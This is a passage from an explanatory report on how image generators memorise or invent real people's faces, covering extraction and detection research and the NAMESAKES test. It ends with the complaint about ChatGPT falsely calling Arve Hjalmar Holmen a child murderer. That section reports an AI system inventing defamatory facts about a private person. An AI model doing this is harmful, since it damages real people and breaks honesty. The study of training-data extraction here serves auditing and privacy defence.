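Grother suggests that people may be better than software at separating twins and at ruling out a match, for example by noticing a small feature that appears in only one of the photographs. Small features are less reliable in generated pictures, because a model can leave out a mole or add one. People are also much worse than software at comparing strangers, so a user's impression that two unfamiliar men look identical adds little evidence beyond the recogniser's score.

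### What a match means for a single portrait

Scaled Overlap cannot identify individual matches because it scores whole datasets. CemiFace's score of 93.3 does not mean that 93.3% of its people are real, and HyperFace's score of 5.1 does not rule out a match for any particular face in it. To find individual cases, the researchers still recommend comparing scores directly, preferably from several recognisers, and then looking at the pictures.

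One could borrow part of the method for output A and compare the accountant's best score with the scores between real people and their nearest strangers. Even a score higher than 99.9% of these could arise by chance, because there are so many portraits. If a company generates a million genuinely new faces, about 1,000 of them will score that high.

The next few matches can be more informative than the best one. The researchers counted the different people among the ten real photographs closest to each synthetic image and most often found six to eight. One person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of images in most datasets, compared with 6.6% for SFace2 and 5.6% for IDNet when matched against their training data. If the accountant's ten closest photographs show eight different men, his image probably doesn't depict a particular real person, but if nine show the same man, the developer has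 a reason to check whether that man was in the training data.

Outsiders usually cannot make that check because many developers do not disclose their training data. *SynthProv* (Singh, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to trace a StyleGAN2 face to the real people who influenced it most, but the method requires access to the generator.

A recogniser is more useful when there is already a reason to suspect one particular person. If a user uploaded a photograph of her neighbour and asked for a portrait, the result only has to be compared with the neighbour, and a match at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million is very unlikely to be chance. The same score is much weaker evidence if the neighbour came forward because he saw the portrait online and thought it looked like him. Everyone who saw it was in effect compared with it, and only the person who found a resemblance complained.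 If 10 million people see the portrait, about ten will match it by chance at that rate, and more if the face belongs to a group for which the recogniser makes more mistakes.

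## Photographs and faces learned from training data: Stable Diffusion

When a face recogniser matches the accountant in output A to a real man, the score can't show whether the resemblance is a coincidence or the model learned his face in training. Comparing the portrait with the training data can sometimes show which. If a training photograph of the man has the same pose, lighting, collar and background, the resemblance is not plausibly a coincidence.

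Much of the research on this concerns Stable Diffusion, because its developers trained it on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so outsiders could compare the model's pictures with the training images. Most of the experiments used versions 1.1 to 2.1, which date from 2022, so the figures may not hold for current generators.

### Recovering training photographs

Nasr and colleagues needed a definition of copying that tolerates tiny changes. For two pictures *a* and *b*, each made of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, they measured the distance

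ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Identical pictures are at distance 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, a training image counted as memorised if the researchers could get the model to produce a picture within 0.15 of it without giving the model that image. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a near-copy of that public figure's Wikipedia portrait, at a distance of 0.031.

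Comparing every generated picture with all 160 million training images would have taken far too long, so the researchers first looked for repetition among the generated pictures. They took the 350,000 most duplicated training images and used each caption as a prompt for 500 pictures, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised a training image. Plain grey backgrounds made many unrelated pictures look alike, so the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by the distance between their worst-matching tiles.

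The researchers then compared the candidates with the training images. Ninety-four met the definition, and the researchers found 15 more by eye. The total of 109 was about one in 3,200 of the images they had tried. In 58% of the recovered images, the main subject was a recognisable person.

Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The researchers had searched among duplicated images, though, so they were unlikely to find images that appeared only once. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual images, they recovered none from Stable Diffusion. They recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual images from Imagen, a larger Google model, and each of the 3 had appeared only once in training. A person whose photograph appears once is therefore still at some risk, but much less than a person whose photograph appears hundreds of times.

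Removing duplicates from the training data only partly prevents the recovery of training images. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny images, Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained a new model. The number of training images they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986.

Whether an image can be extracted from a model also depends on the other images in the training data. *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) examines flow matching, a newer relative of diffusion that many recent image generators use. The experimenters repeated the target images equally often in each training run and changed only the other images of the same class. They could extract 80.7% of the targets when 400 entries for those other images consisted of 25 images repeated 16 times each, but only 18.0% when the 400 entries were all different. If the same holds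 for portraits, a repeated photograph of a man in an unusual uniform is more likely to be extractable than an equally repeated photograph of a man in a suit, because the training data contains many other photographs of men in suits.

Measuring distance across a whole picture has two weaknesses. First, pictures can be close together without any copying. On CIFAR-10, a strict limit of 0.05 mostly flagged blue skies and green landscapes, so the researchers checked whether a generated picture was unusually close to one training image compared with its 50 nearest training images. Second, the measure can miss a copied face in an otherwise new picture. This could happen with the T-shirt prompt, since the person can stay the same while the shirt changes. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026) report in *JaRS* that this kind of partial copying is far more common than copying of whole images.

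### A recognisable face without a copied photograph

Image memorisation means reproducing a particular training image almost exactly, while identity memorisation means producing a person's recognisable face in new images. Stable Diffusion's recognisable picture of Barack Obama is an example of identity memorisation. It did not count as image memorisation because it was more than 0.3 from each of its four nearest training images, at least twice the maximum distance for counting as memorised.

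A developer can reduce image memorisation and leave identity memorisation in place. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this deliberately. It changes how strongly each word of the prompt influences the picture, so that no single word triggers the reproduction of a memorised photograph. In one example, the prompt mentions Emma Watson and her film role as Belle, and the new picture differs from the training photograph but is still meant to show her. The researchers measured similarity to training images and agreement with the prompt, but not whether the faces matched, so the experiment does not establish how well her likeness survived. Even so, evidence that a model does not copy photographs is not evidence that it cannot depict a particular person.

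### How many photographs a model needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the "imitation threshold", the number of training images of a person at which a model starts to produce a recognisable likeness from the person's name. Ideally, they would have trained the same model many times with different numbers of photographs of one person, but they estimated that this could cost $10 million. Instead, they compared different people in models that had already been trained, using 400 celebrities and 400 politicians.

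They first estimated how many training images showed each person. To do this, they found captions containing the person's name and used a face recogniser to discard images that did not show the person, since on average only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a subject contained it. They then generated 1,000 portraits of each person, 200 from each of five prompts, and calculated the average similarity between the faces in the portraits and those in the training images.

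Finally, they sorted the people by number of training images and ran a change-detection program, which looks for places where the average of a sequence shifts. If the scores ran 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.25, 0.27, it would put the change before 0.25. The first such change gave the threshold:

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 images | 234 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 images | 369 images |

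Verma and colleagues also studied art styles and give an overall range of 200 to 600 images, although some art styles needed fewer than 200. To check the results for faces, 15 people rated how closely generated portraits resembled 40 celebrities, half of whom were below the threshold. The ratings agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time.

The method assumes that people are interchangeable, so that a politician with 300 training photographs shows how well the model would draw a different politician if it had 300 of her. To test this, the researchers compared people whose photograph counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in similarity was only 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. But positive and negative differences appear to cancel out in these averages, since the equivalent figures for art styles are below zero. If one woman scores 0.3 more than her neighbour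 in the list and another scores 0.3 less than hers, the average difference is zero, even though neither pair is interchangeable.

The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to be such a case only because the initial count missed images captioned with another spelling of her name. That count found 172 images, and she scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 images had captions with the spelling "Thandie Newton". Her score is therefore consistent with the threshold, but the threshold is harder to apply than it seemed, because anyone counting a person's photographs has to know every nickname, former name and common misspelling.

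The method's second assumption is that every image contributes equally, which is clearly wrong. Cacee Cobb had 706 images, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her poorly. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why their threshold is lower. The method also assumes that nothing else affects both the number of images and the likeness. Famous people probably have more photographs, sharper portraits and more accurate captions, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that image quality and captions could matter.

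The threshold is therefore an average for a group, and a model may still be able to draw a particular man with 150 photographs online. The threshold also does not cover fine-tuning, in which a user trains a finished model further on a few pictures of one person, or people whom the captions never name. For example, a shop's caption may describe only the shirt, so a search by name would miss the person wearing it, however often the shop had reused the picture.

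A prompt without a name may also produce a face that the model learned to associate with a name. Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reports getting close to a film star's likeness with descriptions alone, though the evidence is limited to one very famous woman and to outputs that Fraser selected.

### Noticing copying while the model works

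A developer does not have to wait for a finished picture and search the training data. In Stable Diffusion, the network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely:

estimate used = ε(empty) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

where *s* sets the strength. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise still has a large influence on the layout. With a memorised prompt, the result is nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise, and the difference between the two estimates is unusually large. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use the average size of that difference over *T* steps as a warning:

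d = (1/T) Σ ‖ε(prompt) − ε(empty)‖

If *d* is above a chosen limit, the program can stop or change the prompt. Wen and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts known to produce copies and 2,000 others, using a limit that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The method caught 76.0% of the 500 after the first step of generating a single picture, which took about 0.2 seconds, and 94.4% after ten of the 50 steps.

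In a public service, where copying is presumably rare, most of the first-step check's alarms would still be false. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a copy, fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be correct. That error rate is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a search of the training data, but not if it counts as proof. Copied logos and paintings also set off the check, so an alarm does not establish that the picture contains a person.

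*Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines cross-attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of the prompt influences each part of the picture, using weights that add up to 100%. For ordinary prompts, more than 80% of the weight falls on a meaningless marker at the start of every prompt, and this share grows as the picture nears completion. For memorised prompts, much of the weight stays on a few trigger words or on the markers that follow the prompt.

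They measure how spread out the weights are with entropy:

E = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

where *aᵢ* is the average weight on the *i*th piece. One might expect concentration on trigger words to lower the entropy. Late in the process it does the opposite, because ordinary prompts concentrate even more heavily on the opening marker. For example, weights of 90% on the marker and 10% on one word give an entropy of 0.33, while 40% on the marker and 30% on each of two trigger words give 1.09.

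One layer of the network already separates memorised prompts from ordinary ones at the first step. Using it, Ren and colleagues caught 98.0% of memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 while wrongly flagging 3% of others. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) later reported that the method caught only 11.6% for version 1.4 and 0% for version 2.0 when it could flag only 1% of ordinary prompts. The stricter limit cannot fully explain the drop, because the method also became less accurate at ranking a memorised prompt against an ordinary one, from about 99% correct in the first test to 85% in the second. The second test drew its ordinary prompts from more varied sources, which may account for much of the difference.

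### Detection methods from 2026

Asthana and Belagiannis add a second sign of memorisation to Wen and colleagues' measure. When little noise remains, a memorised prompt tends to push the picture in the direction it would have taken anyway, since both directions lead to the same stored image. Their program checks for this alignment on pure noise, before generation begins. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 93.5% of memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 79.1% for version 2.0, compared with 89.6% and 73.9% for Wen and colleagues' measure alone.

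Mahajan and colleagues can also locate the copied part of a picture. Their program slightly raises or lowers all the values in the noisy picture and measures how far the network's estimate of the clean picture moves. In newly generated areas of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, the estimate moved about 88% as far as the input. In copied areas it moved only about 41% as far, because the network was reproducing stored content and largely ignoring its input. The method could show, for example, that a face was copied while the shirt below it was new. Given a prompt, the program can flag memorisation after 5 of 50 steps, and at a 1% false alarm rate it detected 87.3% of memorised prompts for version 1.4.

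The program did less well on a small model that generates faces without a prompt. The researchers trained this model on the 70,000 Flickr photographs used to train StyleGAN2, after adding a watermark to some and repeating 20 of them 100 times each. At the same false alarm rate, the program detected only 48.3% of the samples with copied material.

Checking at every step also raises the risk of false alarms. If each of 18 checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 60% of new pictures would set one off. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) record the highest score that each of several hundred new pictures reaches at any step, then set the limit so that only about 5% exceed it. Their program caught more than 99% of copies and gave false alarms on about 5% of new pictures. But the test used a small CIFAR-10 model and left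 out pictures that were neither clearly copied nor clearly new, which a developer would find hardest to judge.

*Broken Memories* (2026) proposes another signal, abnormal jumps in the size of the changes from one step to the next. Outsiders cannot calculate it or most of the others for a closed commercial model:

| Sign of copying | What the tester needs | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical pictures from different noise (Nasr and colleagues) | Many outputs, and the training data to confirm a copy | Stable Diffusion 1.4, Imagen |
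| Strong dependence on the prompt (Wen and colleagues) | The network's noise estimates | Stable Diffusion 1 |
| Attention on trigger words (Ren and colleagues) | The attention weights | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 |
| Prompt pushes in the direction already taken (Asthana and Belagiannis) | The network's noise estimates | Mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 |
| Weak response to a changed input (Mahajan and colleagues) | The ability to run the network on altered inputs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, a modified version called Realistic Vision, a small face model |
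| Highest score over all steps (Jing and colleagues) | The network's internal values and labelled examples | A small CIFAR-10 model |

Even the 2026 papers rely mostly on open models from 2022, for which researchers already have lists of memorised prompts. It is hard to predict how current generators would compare, because Nasr and colleagues found more copying in better and larger models, but developers may since have removed more duplicates from their training data. The evidence that newer models still learn faces is firmer. Alper and colleagues detect identity memorisation in state-of-the-art models from their outputs alone.

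### Where did the accountant come from?

For output A, a developer could run the prompt "a middle-aged accountant" several hundred times with different starting noise. If the same man kept appearing in the same pose, the developer could search the training data for his photograph. Finding a near-copy would establish that the portrait came from that photograph. The developer might still not learn his name, since the caption may not include it. The portrait also would not refer to him, because the user asked only for an accountant.

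Finding the accountant's photograph in the training data would prove much less. Stable Diffusion's training data contained so many faces that some would resemble him by chance. The developer would need to find details shared by the photograph and the generated image that do not depend on his appearance, such as the fold of a collar or the shadow on a wall.

The man might have a photograph and want to know whether the developer trained the model on it. Nasr and colleagues tested for this too, relying on a model's tendency to remove noise more accurately from pictures it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, their best basic method identified more than 70% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate, but it required access to the model and training several others for comparison. A positive result would support a complaint about the use of his photograph, but it would not show that the accountant's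 face came from it.

If the search finds no near-copy, the model may still have learned the face from hundreds of different photographs of one man, as it did with Obama. The developer would have to check whether the same face recurs in new poses and settings. A user without access to the model can roughly check this by repeating the prompt. If twenty attempts produce twenty different men, a memorised portrait is less likely, although some prompts produce a copy only with certain starting noise.

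## Telling a remembered face from an invented one: the NAMESAKES test

When a prompt contains a real person's name, as in output B, the model may have learned that person's face or may invent one that suits the name. Comparing the output with a photograph would usually show which, but an auditor checking thousands of names may not have photographs, and someone worried about her privacy may not want to upload hers. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper and colleagues propose a test that needs only the name and the ability to request pictures from the model. It is meant to distinguish identity memorisation from what they call identity fabrication, in which the model makes up a plausible face for a name it does not know.

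### Famous names and altered ones

To develop the test, the researchers needed some people whose faces image models had almost certainly learned and others whose faces they almost certainly hadn't. They started with about 190,000 biographical articles in the English Wikipedia and used page views on 1 January 2026 as a measure of fame. A random sample would have included few very famous people, so they sampled evenly across levels of fame. After they dropped articles without a freely licensed photograph of a face, 1,269 people remained. They range from the singer Shakira, with roughly 100,000 views, to the businessman Remo Ruffini, with about ten.

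Each real name is paired with an altered one. A program replaced every part of the real name with the most similarly spelled name it could find that began with the same letter, so Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster and Katie Holmes became Kathie Holes. None of the altered names belongs to anyone in the 190,000 articles, so a model is unlikely to have learned a face for them. They serve as controls, showing what a model does with a similar-looking name that it probably doesn't associate with a particular person. Alper and colleagues have published the pairs of names with the photographs and page views, so others can repeat the test on newer models.

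### Dispersion and centroid similarity

For each name, the researchers requested four pictures with the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name. They used the same four samples of starting noise for every name. A face recogniser then turned each picture into a face embedding, scaled to length 1. The four embeddings are written *e₁* to *e₄*, and their average is *ē*.

Dispersion measures how far the four faces differ from one another:

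δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

where *k* is the number of pictures, here four. Because every embedding has length 1, this is the same as 1 − ‖ē‖². Four identical faces have an average of length 1 and a dispersion of 0. Faces that point in different directions partly cancel out, which shortens the average and raises the dispersion.

Centroid similarity compares the average face for one name with the averages for the other names in the dataset. If *ê* is *ē* rescaled to length 1, then

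s = max (ê · ê′)

where *ê′* runs over the other names. The result is the cosine similarity to the closest other name, and the remaining names have no effect on it.

In this made-up example, the embeddings have three numbers, where the real ones have 512:

| Name | Embeddings of the four faces | Average | Dispersion | Centroid similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6), (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.9, 0, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.32 |
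| Unknown 1 | (0.8, 0, 0.6), (−0.8, 0, 0.6), (0, 0.8, 0.6), (0, −0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Unknown 2 | (0.8, 0, 0.6), (−0.8, 0, 0.6), (0, 0.8, 0.6), (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.47 | 0.96 |

For the remembered name, the squared length of the average is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, so the dispersion is 0.10. The two unknown names each produce a varied set of faces, but their averages point in almost the same direction.

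A remembered face should score low on both measures. If the model has learned what Jodie Foster looks like, all four pictures show the same woman, and no other name should produce her. If it hasn't learned a face for the name, it has only the sex, age and ethnicity the name suggests. Many faces fit those, so the four pictures differ. But another such name with similar associations produces a similar range of faces and so a similar average.

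The second idea has a precedent in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025), which studied what Midjourney produces when given words it cannot interpret. Unrelated prompts of this kind often produced nearly the same picture. For example, "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

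### How well the signals predict a likeness

The researchers used the Wikipedia photographs only to check the test. They measured true likeness as the average cosine similarity between the four portraits and the photograph. For each image model, they then fitted a formula that predicts this figure from dispersion and centroid similarity, and tested each formula on names they had not used to fit it.

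The table gives R², the share of the variation in likeness that the formula explains. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average for every name. SDXL is a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, and Flux1 is a model from the company Black Forest Labs.

| Model | R², dispersion only | R², centroid similarity only | R², both |
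|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

These are good results for a method that works without a photograph of the person, but the errors are still large. An R² of 0.58 means that the typical error is about 65% of the error from guessing the average every time. For Flux1-Schnell it is about 82%. Some of the error comes from the target, since one photograph and an imperfect recogniser give only a rough measure of likeness.

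The researchers also tested whether the two signals could distinguish real names from altered ones. They report AUC, the chance that the formula scores a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen altered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
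| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The test should do no better when there is no remembered face to detect. A model that has never learned Remo Ruffini's face will treat his name much like the altered version, "Remco Ruffin", and invent a face for both.

The near-chance result also helps rule out the possibility that the high scores came from the formula responding to odd spellings in some of the altered names. If they had, the formula should have separated obscure names from their altered partners just as easily.

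Another check gave mixed results. On SDXL-Base, the researchers compared the altered names with 100 names made by shuffling first names and surnames. The altered names had slightly higher dispersion (0.58 against 0.55), which fits names the model does not know, but slightly lower centroid similarity (0.54 against 0.56), which is slightly closer to the pattern for remembered faces. Both differences are too small to undermine the controls.

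The AUC figures come from a test in which half the names were real. On SDXL-Base, 83% of the names the formula classed as real were real, and it identified 73% of the real names, so it must have wrongly classed about 15% of the altered names as real. If a service's model remembered only one in 100 of the names it received, the formula would be right about at most about 6% of the names it classed as real.

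### Do people see the same likeness?

The likeness score comes from software, so Alper and colleagues checked it against human judgement. They chose 100 celebrities, balanced by demographic group and spread across levels of fame, and showed online workers a real photograph of each beside a portrait from SDXL-Base. Nine workers rated each pair from 1 (different person) to 5 (same person). Their ratings correlated with the software's likeness score at 0.56. This checks the recogniser that supplied the target, and only indirectly the two signals.

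The agreement varied greatly between groups. The table also shows how the test itself performed for each group on SDXL-Base:

| Group | Correlation between ratings and software | R² in predicting likeness | AUC, real against altered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| White | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Men | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
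| Women | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The researchers attribute the lower correlations to known biases in face recognition. The raters may be partly responsible, since people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. The figures are also imprecise because the groups together contain only 100 celebrities.

The other two columns are hard to reconcile. Predictions of likeness were worst for Black people, yet the test was best at separating their real names from altered ones. The same recogniser produces both the signals and the likeness score, so its mistakes may make the predictions worse without making real and altered names harder to separate. The altered names may also suggest a different sex or ethnicity from the originals, because the program matched only their spelling. Chance may explain some of the pattern too, since the dataset includes 938 White people and only 73 Black people.

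Some gaps are wide enough to matter in practice. On Flux1-Dev, R² was 0.44 for men and 0.15 for women, so a test result indicating that the model has not memorized a person's face is less reliable for a woman than for a man.

### Models with little variety

The test is weaker for models that draw similar faces whatever the name. SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell are distilled models, trained to produce in a few steps what a slower model produces in many. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) generated 100 pictures from each of several prompts and measured how much the pictures differed. For the prompt "person", the average difference was 0.484 for SDXL and 0.347 for a distilled version.

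Four similar portraits are weaker evidence of a remembered face when the model would draw similar portraits for anybody. Centroid similarity partly corrects for this, because a stock face that appears under many names gives all those names a high score. On Flux1-Schnell, it was the better of the two signals. The signals were almost uncorrelated on every model except SDXL-Base, which is why combining them helped so much on the others.

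Distillation is not the only cause. Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked models for scenes with two to seven unnamed people and found that many repeated the same faces within and across pictures. On their measure of how much faces vary across pictures, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 89.8 out of 100, Flux-Dev 50.5, Google's Nano Banana 42.7 and the open model HiDream 16.2. Low dispersion would be much weaker evidence of a remembered face from HiDream than from GPT-Image-1, so anyone using the test has to refit the formula for each model.

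Developers can restore some of the lost variety. Gandikota and Bau used the slower model for the first step and the distilled model for the rest, which raised the figure for "person" to 0.461. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a video model. For a prompt about a boy lighting sparklers, distillation reduced variety from 0.113 to 0.082, and the correction raised it to 0.132. Changes like these would alter the dispersion of every name, so a formula fitted before the change could give wrong answers afterwards.

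Even a well-fitted formula applies to only one model. SDXL reproduced the actress Casey Wilson's face fairly well, with a likeness score above 0.37. The Flux models invented generic faces that scored below 0.07. Users have speculated that Flux's developers removed or rewrote names in the training captions.

### One name, several people

When two people share a name, the test cannot show whose face the model has learned. Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. Four matching pictures of the player would suggest that the model has learned a face for the name, but not that it has learned the researcher's face. The same applies to an ordinary person with a celebrity's name. If a model had learned both Jordans' faces and generated two pictures of each, dispersion would rise and the test might wrongly indicate that it had learned neither.

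Faces and names also change. A model may have learned how someone looked 30 years ago, or may link a woman's face only to a former name. If most pictures captioned with a man's name showed his brother, the model could draw the brother every time, and the test would classify the face as remembered without detecting that it was the wrong person's.

For these reasons, Alper and colleagues advise against relying on the test alone to decide whether a model has memorised a particular person. It is more useful for comparing results across many names, such as to see whether a new version of a model has memorised fewer people than the last. The test can still tell an individual something. If four images generated from a woman's name show different strangers, the model probably hasn't learned her face. If they all show the same face, she can check whether it is hers.

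### Running the test during generation

The test needs several pictures for each name, so a service that normally makes one would have to do four times the work to make four. Gandikota and Bau measured 9.22 seconds per picture for SDXL and 0.64 seconds for the distilled version, so four pictures take about 37 seconds or 2.6 seconds. The faster model is quick to test, but dispersion works worst on distilled models.

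Two pictures may be enough for some purposes. With two, R² fell from 0.58 to 0.49 on SDXL-Base and from 0.35 to 0.25 on Flux1-Dev, but the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.05. Some services already make several pictures for each prompt, so they could calculate dispersion without making extra ones. The Midjourney dataset that Simonen and colleagues released, for example, has four per prompt.

A service might also stop the extra pictures early. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* that when a prompt produces nearly the same picture from any starting noise, the similarity is detectable long before the pictures are finished. Gandikota and Bau found that SDXL settles a picture's structure after about 30% of its steps. Stopping three extra pictures at that point would reduce the total computation from 4 pictures' worth to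 1.9. However, a picture's structure may be clear before the face is, so a developer would have to test whether a recogniser can identify people from such rough images.

Checks that work within a single generation need less computation, but they test for copied images, so even a perfect one could miss a remembered face in a new picture. The check in *Broken Memories* needs only about 50 ordinary pictures to establish what is normal, adds about 0.01 seconds per picture, and reached an AUC above 0.999 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Other checks of this kind have been less accurate. Joo and colleagues measured how strongly the prompt influenced the first step, and at a 5% false alarm rate they flagged 289 of 500 prompts that earlier research had listed as memorised.

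For public figures, it is probably most practical to run the test in advance, since the result depends only on the model and the name. Testing all 190,000 people in the Wikipedia articles with four SDXL pictures each would take one processor about 81 days, or 100 processors less than a day. The service would then only have to check the name in a prompt against a list of results. Most private individuals would be missing from the list, but few are likely to appear in the hundreds of training photographs that a model typically needs to learn a face.

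Testing in advance would not cover likenesses that a service looks up while generating an image. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, a guide for developers, explains that one of Google's models can use pictures from a web search as a visual reference. Google does not allow this search to be used for people. If another service did, the same face could appear in all four portraits even though the model had never learned it. The test result would then correctly predict a likeness but wrongly suggest that the model remembered the face.

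### Portraits requested without a name

The test cannot show whether output A, the portrait of "a middle-aged accountant", depicts a real man. One could calculate the dispersion of four such portraits, but the researchers fitted their formulas to prompts containing names. The accountants may look alike because the model draws a narrow range of faces for that job, or because it draws similar middle-aged men for every prompt. The test also lacks a suitable control here, because a job title has no equivalent of an altered name. A man who recognised himself in one of the pictures would still need a comparison with the training data.

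The test is no more useful for output D. When a user uploads a photograph of her neighbour and asks for a new background, his face should appear in all four results because she supplied it. Low dispersion then shows that the edit preserved his face, but not whether the model was trained on images of him.

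## Names in generated text: real, misdescribed and invented people

Anyone with a photograph of a person can check whether an image generated from that person's name shows the right face. Generated text is harder to check because a language model can write equally fluent biographies of famous, obscure and nonexistent people. The best-known complaint about such a biography comes from Norway.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the invented murders

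Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond near their home in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill a third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. In its complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) states that nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime.

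Some of the answer was true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb calls the age gap in the answer "eerily similar" to the real one.

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase mistakes. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune its model, restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and consider a fine. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI had argued in an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth that it could block the data for certain prompts but not correct it. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that Holmen's complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls him a murderer, but argues that the false information may remain in the model.

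No authority has yet decided whether the answer broke the law. noyb had argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model, but the Irish Data Protection Commission took over as lead authority. Twenty months after filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with no new entry since June 2025.

### What made the answer about him?

The name, the true details and the question each connected the answer to Holmen. If ChatGPT had placed him in Bergen with two daughters, the answer would still have been a false statement about him, because he had asked about himself by name. If he had asked for an invented murderer and ChatGPT had described an unnamed father of three from Trondheim, the details would have fitted many families, and nobody would have had a reason to think of him.

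Holmen's name identified him, and the wording of his question made the answer a claim about him, because "Who is...?" is a request for facts about a real person. If he had asked for a crime story and the killer had been given his name, the case would have been closer to *Hulton v Jones*, where readers recognised a real barrister in an invented character. The true details made the claim easier to believe and would have helped convince an acquaintance that it was about the right Holmen.

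The source of those details is less clear. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and that noyb released only a screenshot of the murder answer. The earlier messages could have supplied the town. noyb says ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off and other accounts could produce the same answer, but it has not published evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, though this is weak evidence about the version Holmen used.

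The details could also have come from training, or from chance. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, having three sons is not unusual, and the answer contained many other details that did not fit. Holmen would have trouble finding out which explanation is right. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a separate case in which OpenAI explained that it has no index linking its training data to particular people. OpenAI could search for an email address, but this would not find everything about the person. But the answer was about Holmen whichever explanation is right.

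### Known and unknown names inside a model

A model that had learned nothing about Holmen could have said it did not know him. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why models sometimes decline such questions and sometimes invent an answer. They used two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1.

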